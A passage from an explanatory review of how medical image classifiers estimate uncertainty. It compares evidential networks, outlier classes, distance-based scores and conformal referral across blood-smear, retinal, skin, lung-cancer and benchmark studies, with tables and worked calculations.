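Xia and colleagues change two parts of the evidential method. They add a "pooling loss" that aims to make the evidence less biased between classes, and they replace a fixed starting distribution with a learnable prior. They report better results than existing methods on benchmark data with several degrees of imbalance and on naturally imbalanced health data. These changes could help with a rare disease that appears in the training data, but it is less clear why they would help with one that doesn't, since there would be no examples to give more weight to.

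Class imbalance probably does not explain the Parkinson's results. The evidential classifier also did worse on finger tapping, where the two classes were fairly close in size if the data were those of Islam and colleagues.

### Four versions of one network for blood smears

In *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026) included the ordinary softmax network that was missing from the Parkinson's comparison. They trained an 18-layer ResNet in four ways: with softmax, with Monte Carlo dropout, with the 2018 evidential loss, and with that loss but without its penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The networks classified microscope images of blood as benign or as one of three forms of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia.

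Hasan and colleagues developed the classifiers on a collection of 3,562 pictures from 89 people and tested them on 3,242 pictures from a second collection. They trained each version five times with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The table gives the averages for the unaltered test pictures. Its last column gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, using u for the evidential networks, entropy for softmax and mutual information for dropout.

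| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Error detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.9992 | 0.0016 | 0.003 | 0.998 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.9990 | 0.0023 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| Evidential, no penalty | 0.9984 | 0.0324 | 0.144 | 0.984 |
| Evidential, with penalty | 0.9986 | 0.0340 | 0.149 | 0.994 |

Softmax had the best average in every column. It also had the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. For that curve, Hasan and colleagues ranked every method's answers by top probability, not by u. But at an accuracy of 0.999, each run has only about three to five errors, so the last column depends on how each score happened to rank those few pictures. The differences in calibration are much larger and harder to dismiss.

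### How ignorance limits confidence

An evidential network shares its ignorance mass equally among the classes, so a high u limits the top probability. With four classes and a u of 0.5, the top probability is at most 0.625. Hasan and colleagues prove the general rule for K classes:

top probability ≤ 1 − u(K − 1)/K

A low u does not guarantee a correct answer. If a network produces 396 units of evidence for one wrong class and none for the others, u is 0.01 and the network's confidence in the wrong class is 0.99.

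A second theorem gives the lowest Brier score possible at a given u:

Brier score ≥ u²(K − 1)/K

The score reaches this minimum when all the belief is on the right class. For example, with four classes and u = 0.2, the right class has a probability of 0.85 and each of the others has 0.05. The squared distance from the truth is 0.15² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.03.

Hasan and colleagues measured values close to these. The evidential networks were right on more than 99.8% of the unaltered pictures, but their average confidence was only about 0.85, and their Brier scores were 0.032 and 0.034. Their average u on these pictures was probably nearly 0.2.

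Nearly all of the calibration error of 0.149 must come from underconfidence, because overconfidence can add no more to it than the share of wrong answers, which was less than 0.002. Hasan and colleagues warn that neither calibration error nor the Brier score is enough to establish underconfidence, but calibration error and accuracy together do establish it here. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but a clinic that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 might refer a large share of its patients for no benefit. It would need a lower threshold for these networks.

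### Evidence without an upper limit

The penalty in the 2018 loss leaves out the evidence for the labelled class. Tang and colleagues had argued that this lets the evidence grow too large, and Hasan and colleagues prove that no finite amount of it minimizes the loss. If a picture has c units of evidence for its labelled class and none for the others, the loss is

K(K − 1)/(K + c)² + (K − 1)(K + 2c)/((K + c)²(K + c + 1))

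The first term is the squared error and the second is the variance. The penalty is zero whatever its weight, because it covers only the other classes. With four classes, the formula gives these values:

| Evidence for the labelled class | Ignorance u | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

As the evidence grows, the loss keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it. Most of the drop comes early, and raising the evidence from 100 units to 1,000 lowers the loss by less than 0.002. So in practice the evidence may stop growing long before it becomes enormous, and its final level depends partly on how long training lasts.

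Hasan and colleagues' results illustrate this. For one seed, they compared two saved versions of each network, one chosen for validation accuracy and the other for validation Brier score. For the evidential network with the penalty, these came from epochs 2 and 19. Both versions classified every validation picture correctly, but the Brier score fell from 0.031 to 0.012. By the theorem, average u was at most 0.20 at epoch 2 and at most 0.13 at epoch 19. The network was trained on no new patients between the two epochs, so a fall in u of this kind does not mean that it had less left to learn.

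The main comparison used the version of each network with the best validation accuracy. For the seed examined, this was epoch 2 for both evidential networks, epoch 5 for dropout and epoch 14 for softmax. The evidential networks' poor calibration may therefore come partly from stopping so early. By epoch 2, the penalty had reached at most a fifth of its full weight, so the networks trained with and without it had little chance to differ.

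How Hasan and colleagues split the development pictures probably contributed to these early stops. They set aside a random 20% for validation, but the collection had no patient identifiers, so they could not keep each person's pictures together. If the roughly 40 pictures per person are spread fairly evenly, nearly everyone has pictures in both parts, and a network can do well on validation by recognizing features of individual patients or slides. A perfect validation score after two epochs is then weak evidence that the network will classify new patients' pictures well.

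Hasan and colleagues did not use the second collection for training or for choosing a version, but it may be similar to the first. Both come from Tehran, and overlap in patient characteristics or laboratory methods cannot be ruled out from the available records. The 99.9% accuracy on the second collection also suggests that the two are very similar.

### Altered pictures

To make the test harder, Hasan and colleagues altered the 3,242 pictures with blur, brightness changes, staining changes and random noise, each at three strengths. All four methods received the same altered pictures. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy followed by the AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over the three strengths.

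| Change | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Evidential, no penalty | Evidential, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.989; 0.986 | 0.986; 0.981 | 0.989; 0.974 | 0.987; 0.978 |
| Brightness | 0.894; 0.945 | 0.882; 0.931 | 0.867; 0.935 | 0.868; 0.936 |
| Staining | 0.691; 0.724 | 0.723; 0.770 | 0.711; 0.738 | 0.685; 0.766 |
| Noise | 0.432; 0.783 | 0.471; 0.734 | 0.526; 0.806 | 0.513; 0.830 |

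Softmax detected errors best under blur and brightness changes, dropout under staining changes, and the evidential network with the penalty under noise. Averaged over all 12 conditions, the evidential network with the penalty had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.860 for softmax and 0.854 for dropout. This is the study's best result for the ignorance score. Most of the advantage over softmax comes from noise and staining, under which the networks misclassified between 28% and 57% of the pictures. A laboratory should probably discard pictures that noisy before any network classifies them.

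The evidential networks were also better calibrated under noise, with calibration errors of 0.317 without the penalty and 0.337 with it, against 0.500 for softmax. Part of this advantage may come from being less confident on all pictures rather than from sensitivity to the noise. Their average confidence on unaltered pictures was already about 0.15 below softmax's, and lower confidence reduces calibration error when accuracy collapses. An error above 0.3 is still severe overconfidence, since these networks misclassified nearly half of the noisy pictures.

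Averaged over the 12 conditions, the penalty raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.0145, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and increased the calibration error by 0.012. In at least one seed, the penalty had only a small fraction of its full weight, so these differences may be due more to random variation than to the penalty.

### Five runs are too few

Hasan and colleagues made 390 statistical comparisons, covering six pairs of methods, 13 sets of pictures and five measures. None was significant, but they acknowledge that their test could not have produced a significant result with only five seeds.

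The test uses the difference between two methods in each of the five runs. If neither method is better, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all five favour the same one is 2 in 32, or 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce. It is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so even a method that won every run by a wide margin would not count as significantly better.

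A sixth seed would have allowed a single comparison to reach significance, since the smallest possible p-value would then be 2/64, or 0.031. With 390 comparisons, some p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so Hasan and colleagues applied a correction that requires the smallest to be below 0.05/390. The test needs at least 14 seeds to produce a p-value that low.

The lack of significant results therefore does not show that the methods are equally good. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to decide the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. At the medium noise level, the penalty changed the Brier score by an average of −0.0024, with a standard deviation of 0.0496 across seeds. The 95% interval for the true average runs from about −0.06 to 0.06, so the penalty could help, hurt or make little difference.

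Running more seeds would still measure only the variation between training runs, because every run used the same split of the same patients. The rule for choosing which version of a network to keep can also matter more than the choice of method. In the one seed where Hasan and colleagues tried another rule, it raised the softmax network's accuracy under medium noise by 8.4 percentage points and its AUROC for detecting errors by 0.141. The AUROC gain is three times the gap between softmax and the better evidential network in the noise row of the table.

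Every test picture belonged to one of the four trained classes, so the study has no results for other blood diseases. It also leaves out ensembles and temperature scaling.

### An evidential classifier on unfamiliar scans

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that built UIOS, did test an evidential classifier on unfamiliar pictures, in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. They trained networks on cross-sectional scans of the retina in four classes: normal, drusen (deposits under the retina), swelling due to diabetes, and abnormal new blood vessels. The table gives the AUROC for separating three other sets of pictures from the familiar ones. Their own method, egRUE, reconstructs each picture from the network's internal features and measures uncertainty by the reconstruction error, with more weight on the parts of the picture that matter most to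 the prediction.

| Method | Trained conditions, another source | Untrained conditions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.674 | 0.386 | 0.826 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.661 | 0.392 | 0.844 |
| Ensemble | 0.739 | 0.497 | 0.900 |
| Bayesian network | 0.742 | 0.734 | 0.896 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.633 | 0.669 | 0.760 |
| egRUE | 0.961 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

On conditions absent from the training data, which matter most in a clinic, the evidential classifier clearly beat softmax entropy, dropout and the ensemble, though not the Bayesian network. Softmax entropy and dropout did worse than guessing, meaning they were usually more certain about the unfamiliar scans than about the familiar ones. An ignorance score should prevent this failure, and the evidential classifier's score did so to some extent.

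But the untrained conditions include age-related macular degeneration, and both drusen and abnormal new vessels are signs of that disease. A network that confidently labelled such a scan "drusen" might have been partly right. The evidential classifier also scored lowest in the table on the other two sets. On scans of the trained conditions, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.624, compared with 0.665 for dropout, 0.701 for the Bayesian network and 0.757 for the ensemble.

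egRUE's scores are remarkable, but they may not be what a clinic wants. An AUROC of 0.961 for trained conditions from another source means that the method detects a change of source almost as well as a new disease. After a change of scanner, a clinic might have to refer nearly everyone.

### Doctors who see the score

All these comparisons count a referred error as prevented, which is true only if the doctor notices the error. Wang and colleagues tested this with five medical experts and nine pictures of blood cells. The network had classified three correctly with low uncertainty, three wrongly with high uncertainty and three wrongly with low uncertainty. The experts saw each picture with the network's answer and uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the answer.

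The experts agreed with wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent excessive trust in a network. The result is consistent with that, but the scores were misleading for half of the wrong answers, and the paper does not report how the 12 responses were split between high-uncertainty and low-uncertainty pictures. It also did not compare these experts with others who saw no scores, so the scores may have reduced agreement from a higher level. The scores came from egRUE, but a confident error with a low u from an evidential network would present doctors with the same problem.

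The experts then saw which parts of each picture had contributed most to the uncertainty. This generally lowered their confidence in wrong answers that had high uncertainty scores. For wrong answers with low scores, the effect was mixed, and in four of 15 responses the experts became more confident in the wrong answer. In all four, the expert said that the explanation matched their own reasons for being unsure.

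Thirty responses from five people give only a rough estimate of how often doctors accept wrong answers, but this could make referral much less useful. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and refers 60 of them to doctors. If the doctors accepted 40% of the wrong answers they saw, 24 of the 60 would remain, leaving 64 errors in total instead of 40. A clinic might avoid some of these by hiding the network's answer until the doctor has made a diagnosis.

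## Alternatives: a class for the unknown, and distance from known cases

An evidential network trains only on familiar pictures, and its loss does not require a high ignorance mass, u, on any others. Other methods constrain the network's behaviour on unfamiliar pictures directly, either by adding a class for "none of these" or by measuring how far a picture lies from the known cases.

### An extra logit that outgrows the others

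Adding a class is not enough by itself. Along a ray, the logit of an ordinary extra class follows a linear formula like all the others, so a known class can still win with a probability near 1. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoid this by building the extra logit from squares. Their method, PreLoad, takes the features gᵢ that feed the last layer and computes

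known class k: zₖ = Σ wₖᵢ gᵢ + bₖ

unknown: z = Σ vᵢ gᵢ² + c, with every vᵢ above zero

Far from the training data, the features of a ReLU network and the logits of the known classes grow at most in proportion to distance. The extra logit grows with the square of distance, so its lead over them eventually grows without limit. The weights vᵢ have to be positive because a negative one could lower the extra logit instead.

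Take the earlier example with logits 0.5x and −0.5x, and add an extra logit of 0.1x² − 3. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| x | Top known class, ordinary network | Top known class, with the extra logit | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Rashid and colleagues prove that for almost every input, the extra class has the highest probability once the input is far enough out. They assume that no two features change at the same rate along the ray, which ensures that at least one keeps growing. Real networks may break this assumption, because a ReLU can set several features to zero at once, but the proof still works if at least one feature keeps growing. If none does, the known classes' logits level off too, and confidence stays below 1 but may still be high.

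The theorem does not specify how far an input must be from the training data for its guarantee to hold. In the example, if the training data lay between −2 and 2, the network would still be 95% confident at x = 5, well outside that range. Closer to the data, the network's confidence depends on training. Like prior networks, PreLoad trains on unfamiliar examples, using 300,000 assorted photographs labelled as the extra class.

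To test the guarantee, Rashid and colleagues multiplied random noise images by 10,000 and set each network's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. PreLoad accepted none of the noise images on any of five datasets, while an ordinary network accepted at least 99%. A network with an ordinary extra class was erratic, accepting 20% on average on CIFAR-10. The reported margin of error is consistent with it accepting all the noise images in one of five runs and none in the others.

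The next table shows the percentage of more realistic unfamiliar pictures that each method accepted, averaged over six collections. The density model estimates how common a picture's features were in training. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given an unfamiliar example.

| Trained on | Ordinary network | Density model | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
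|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.9 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Clothing | 70.6 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| House numbers | 23.7 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

PreLoad did about as well as the ordinary extra class, so the squares seem to add little beyond the guarantee. The large gains over the ordinary network probably come from the unfamiliar training examples. The averages may also make every method look better than it is, because two of the six collections are noise. The density model rejected all the distant noise, as PreLoad did, but was much worse on realistic pictures, so success far from the data poorly predicts success nearby.

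PreLoad comes with no guarantee for a tuberculosis X-ray whose features match those of pneumonia, because its extra logit depends on the same features as the other logits.

### Rare skin conditions as outlier classes

Examples of the right kind may help with near inputs. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier of skin conditions for which Google researchers had such examples. They had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, and each case included up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as familiar. The other 199 conditions were each rare but together made up 22% of the cases.

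They divided the rare conditions into groups of 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing. No condition or patient appeared in more than one group. The test therefore measured whether training on some rare conditions helps a network recognize others as unfamiliar, as it would need to in a hospital.

The simplest way to use the training outliers is to put them all in one reject class. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 conditions its own class, even those with only one or two cases. The network has 94 outputs, and its unfamiliarity score is the sum of the 68 outlier probabilities. The loss has two levels:

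loss = −log p(correct condition) + λ · (−log p(correct group))

The groups are "familiar" and "outlier", and the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its conditions. Suppose the network gives a rare training condition a probability of 0.2. The first term is −log 0.2, or 1.61, wherever the remaining 0.8 goes. If 0.5 goes to other rare conditions, the group term is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If the whole 0.8 goes to familiar conditions, the group term is also 1.61. The group term therefore penalizes confusing a rare condition with a familiar one more than confusing it with another rare one. A new condition matches none of the 68 rare training conditions, but their probabilities may still add up to a high outlier score.

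The table gives the AUROC for separating the 937 test cases of rare conditions from the 1,192 familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance is how far a case is from the nearest class average in the network's features, scaled by the spread of the training cases.

| Method | Trained on rare conditions | Detection, AUROC | Accuracy on familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.721 | 69.1% |
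| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| Single reject class | Yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0 | Yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |

Most of the gain over the single reject class came from giving each rare condition its own class. The group term added 0.011 but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and at λ = 1 accuracy fell to 50.5%. With three other kinds of pretraining, the two-level loss again improved detection of rare conditions over a single reject class, but it lowered accuracy on familiar conditions by 2.3 to 5.3 points.

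Performance depended heavily on the variety of outliers used in training. Training on 17 rare conditions gave an AUROC of 0.731, hardly better than softmax confidence, while 34 gave 0.774 and 51 gave 0.787. The score was still rising at 68. A hospital with examples of only a few rare diseases is therefore unlikely to gain much from this method.

An ensemble of five networks with two kinds of pretraining did best, with an AUROC of 0.830 and 76.3% accuracy. An ensemble with a single reject class and older pretraining reached 0.764 and 72.9%. On the 64 cases whose conditions could cause death or permanent harm if untreated, the first ensemble's AUROC was 0.892 and the second's was 0.816.

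### The cost of a misdiagnosis

Guha Roy and colleagues also compared these two ensembles by totalling penalty points for their mistakes. A wrong diagnosis adds 1 point, and so does giving a rare case any diagnosis, since the network can only name familiar conditions. Referring a familiar case adds 0.5 points, and correct decisions add none. The better ensemble had the lower penalty whatever share of the rare cases the two had to catch, and its penalty was lowest when it caught 92% of them.

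That threshold probably leads to many referrals. If the scores of familiar and rare cases follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.83, a threshold that catches 92% of the rare cases also refers about half of the familiar ones. The penalties favor referral, since referring all 2,129 test cases would incur 596 penalty points, compared with about 1,220 for diagnosing them all.

The test set also overstates the benefit of referral, because 44% of its cases were rare conditions, compared with 22% in the full data. At 22%, referring everyone and diagnosing everyone would incur about the same total penalty, so the best threshold would probably refer fewer people. The penalties also treat a missed melanoma and a missed wart as equally bad. Guha Roy and colleagues call the penalties approximations, and a clinic would have to choose its own.

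### A wrapper for lung cancer slides

A hospital without a large collection of rare cases can still measure how far a new picture lies from the training data. TRUECAM, built by researchers in Nashville and Hong Kong, does this for microscope slides of tumours. It is a wrapper, meaning it adds checks around an existing network. Vanderbilt Health announced its publication in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. The preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains how it works.

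The main task is to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the program cuts it into hundreds to tens of thousands of tiles and averages their results. TRUECAM changes the network so that tiles that look different also have features that are far apart. Its new last layer is a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as a tile's features get farther from those of the training tiles.

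TRUECAM withholds information at three points. At one of them, it discards tiles that do not help with the diagnosis, such as normal or inflamed tissue. Zhang and colleagues identified these by sorting the training tiles into three clusters: one mostly adenocarcinoma, one mostly squamous cell carcinoma, and one a mixture. Retraining without the mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of the tiles, made the network more accurate, while removing the same number of tiles at random made it less accurate.

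TRUECAM also sets aside whole slides that look unfamiliar, and it uses conformal prediction to withhold a diagnosis when both types of cancer remain plausible. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, a hospital takes labelled slides held back from training and finds a cut-off such that the model gave the true diagnosis at least that probability in 95% of them. If the cut-off is 0.2, a new patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one diagnosis. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both types pass the cut-off, so the case goes to a pathologist.

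The resulting set of diagnoses contains the right one for about 95% of new patients, if they come from the same source as the held-back patients. With two classes, the rule in this example refers everyone whose top probability is 0.8 or less. So conformal prediction of this kind is a principled way to choose the threshold, but it does not change which patients rank as most uncertain.

### Errors before and after

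In the preprint's main test, Inception-v3, an ordinary network, was 84.3% accurate and misclassified 14 patients, so the test group must have had about 90 patients. With TRUECAM set to 95% coverage, the network misclassified fewer than four and referred about 15.

Referral accounts for only part of this improvement. TRUECAM's version of the network was about 90% accurate before it referred anyone, so it made about nine errors. Referring the 15 patients removed five or six of these, whereas referring 15 at random would have removed one or two.

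At 99% coverage the error rate fell by 93.8%, but well over half of the patients got no diagnosis, and a pathologist would have had to read their cases. By the preprint's figures, a version that kept all the tiles correctly diagnosed only about 32 of the 90 patients, and discarding tiles did not raise that number.

Zhang and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to the ordinary network and to one with Monte Carlo dropout. At the same coverage, the distance-aware network gave about as many wrong diagnoses as the other two but more correct ones, so fewer cases needed referral. This is close to the comparison that a clinic needs. However, the distance-aware network was also the most accurate classifier, so its advantage may come entirely from accuracy rather than from a better measure of uncertainty.

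To test unfamiliar slides, they used 631 patients with cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, uterus or eye. About two-thirds had bladder cancer, which can look much like lung cancer. When the 631 patients made up half of the total and nothing screened them out, coverage fell from 95% to 47.8%, about as expected, since neither diagnosis could be right for them.

With Inception-v3, a score based on the average top probability of the tiles identified these patients better than the distance-based score did. Its AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the same kind of score from the ordinary network. Distance did better than the probability score with UNI and CONCH, two foundation models pretrained on large collections of pathology images. Its AUROC was 0.967 for UNI and 0.984 for CONCH, against 0.882 and 0.750 for the probability score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that richer features make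 distance more informative, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that distance fails when a network's features for dogs and cats overlap.

Screening with Inception-v3 had to flag 39% of the familiar cases to catch 99% of the unfamiliar ones. TRUECAM can instead let some unfamiliar slides through and compensate by withholding more diagnoses. This kept coverage near 95% for a wide range of mixtures, but it also increases referrals.

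The journal version adds images from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong, according to Vanderbilt Health. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university where the lead researcher works, reports that TRUECAM also works for breast, brain and kidney cancers and in a test with 46 classes. Neither announcement gives error rates for these tests. No pathologists read the referred cases in the preprint's tests, so its error counts cover only the cases that the program classified itself.

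### Where distance and confidence each fail

A network can classify an unfamiliar picture correctly and misclassify a familiar one. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested whether the same score can detect both unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The unfamiliar pictures were 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. Each still showed one of the trained classes, so the test resembles a change of equipment more than a new disease.

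The table gives AUROCs for an 18-layer ResNet.

| Score | Skin, finding rulers | Skin, finding errors | Breast, finding annotations | Breast, finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Ensemble confidence | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |

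Softmax confidence was close to chance at detecting rulers and annotations, but it detected errors better than distance did. On the ultrasound images, distance was close to chance at detecting errors. The pattern was the same with a second network design.

To find out why confidence scores failed to detect the rulers and annotations, Anthony and Kamnitsas erased them by hand from all 478 pictures and compared the network's answers before and after. Sometimes the ruler or annotation had made the network more confident, perhaps because it resembled a pattern associated with one class in the training data. In some cases the network's answer was right only when the ruler or annotation was present. Such answers count as correct when errors are measured, although they could become wrong if the clinic changes its rulers.

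Distance has a different weakness because it measures how unusual a picture is, which need not depend on how hard the diagnosis is. A ruler at the edge of a photograph may make it unusual without hiding the mole, and an ordinary photograph may show a mole that looks halfway between two classes. Rejecting pictures by distance removed many of those with artefacts, but accuracy on the remaining pictures was sometimes lower than on the full set.

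Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both scores, first rejecting pictures that are too far from the training data and then those with low confidence. The remaining predictions were more accurate and less dependent on artefacts. Using both scores makes sense because they catch different problems. But two filters also reject more pictures than one, and the study did not compare them with a single stricter threshold that rejected the same number, so it does not show that using both leaves fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

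### Benchmarks of unfamiliar medical images

A larger benchmark, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), supports the first half of their finding. It compared 24 methods on 14 sets of medical images, using classifiers for cells in tumour tissue, surgical instruments and brain scans. The table gives the AUROC for near inputs, such as other tumours, other operations and brains with strokes. ViM combines features with logits, and energy is the detector based on the softmax denominator.

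| Score | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.532 | 0.530 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

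The scores based on probabilities or logits were close to chance at detecting unfamiliar images. One reason is that the surgical network was more confident on unfamiliar operations than on familiar ones. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its mean confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic surgery on pigs. On everyday photographs, however, scores based on logits tended to do better than scores based on features alone, so the ranking of scores on ImageNet is a poor guide to which will work best in a hospital.

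The top result is much weaker evidence than it appears. The method that combines all layers learned its layer weights from examples that included unfamiliar images, and Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the methods on samples from the same near collections as the test. They also call its results potentially misleading, because it relies heavily on changes in how an image was made. It detected dog tumours imaged on another scanner almost perfectly, but did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and laboratory as the training images.

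This may also explain why Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence on Google's skin photographs. The familiar and rare conditions came from the same clinics, so only the disease was new. Guha Roy and colleagues give another reason, that some conditions had too few cases for a reliable estimate of their spread across 512 features. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make distance less useful to a clinic trying to find rare diseases. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) claims more broadly that both logit-based and distance-based methods get worse when all the training pictures come from one narrow domain, such as medical imaging.

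### Benchmarks of errors on familiar images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether scores can identify wrong answers, which Gutbrod and colleagues did not, and found that no score consistently beat softmax confidence on images ranging from kidney cells to retinal photographs. Where they could, they used the same network design and training settings for the different scores, so that a better classifier would not be mistaken for a better score. Softmax confidence was again competitive when they repeated the comparison with two other designs.

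One of the scores, TrustScore, divides an input's distance to the nearest training case of any other class by its distance to the nearest case of the predicted class. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax on the kidney-cell and pneumonia datasets, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. Distance is thus less reliable when the classes are hard to separate, which is also when a confidence score is most needed.

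All the scores separated wrong answers from correct ones better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.75. But at thresholds that referred 20% of the correct answers, they still missed a large share of the wrong ones on most datasets.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested their methods only on images from the trained classes, none deliberately altered, so their result does not conflict with Gutbrod and colleagues'. Softmax confidence can be the best simple way to find errors on familiar diseases and still be nearly useless for finding unfamiliar images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of confidence scores on medical images that differed from the training data, where again no single score was best in every setting. Bernhardt and colleagues advise testing a referral system on the actual clinical task before relying on it. If a hospital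 also expects images from new scanners or of diseases absent from the training data, the test should include examples of both.
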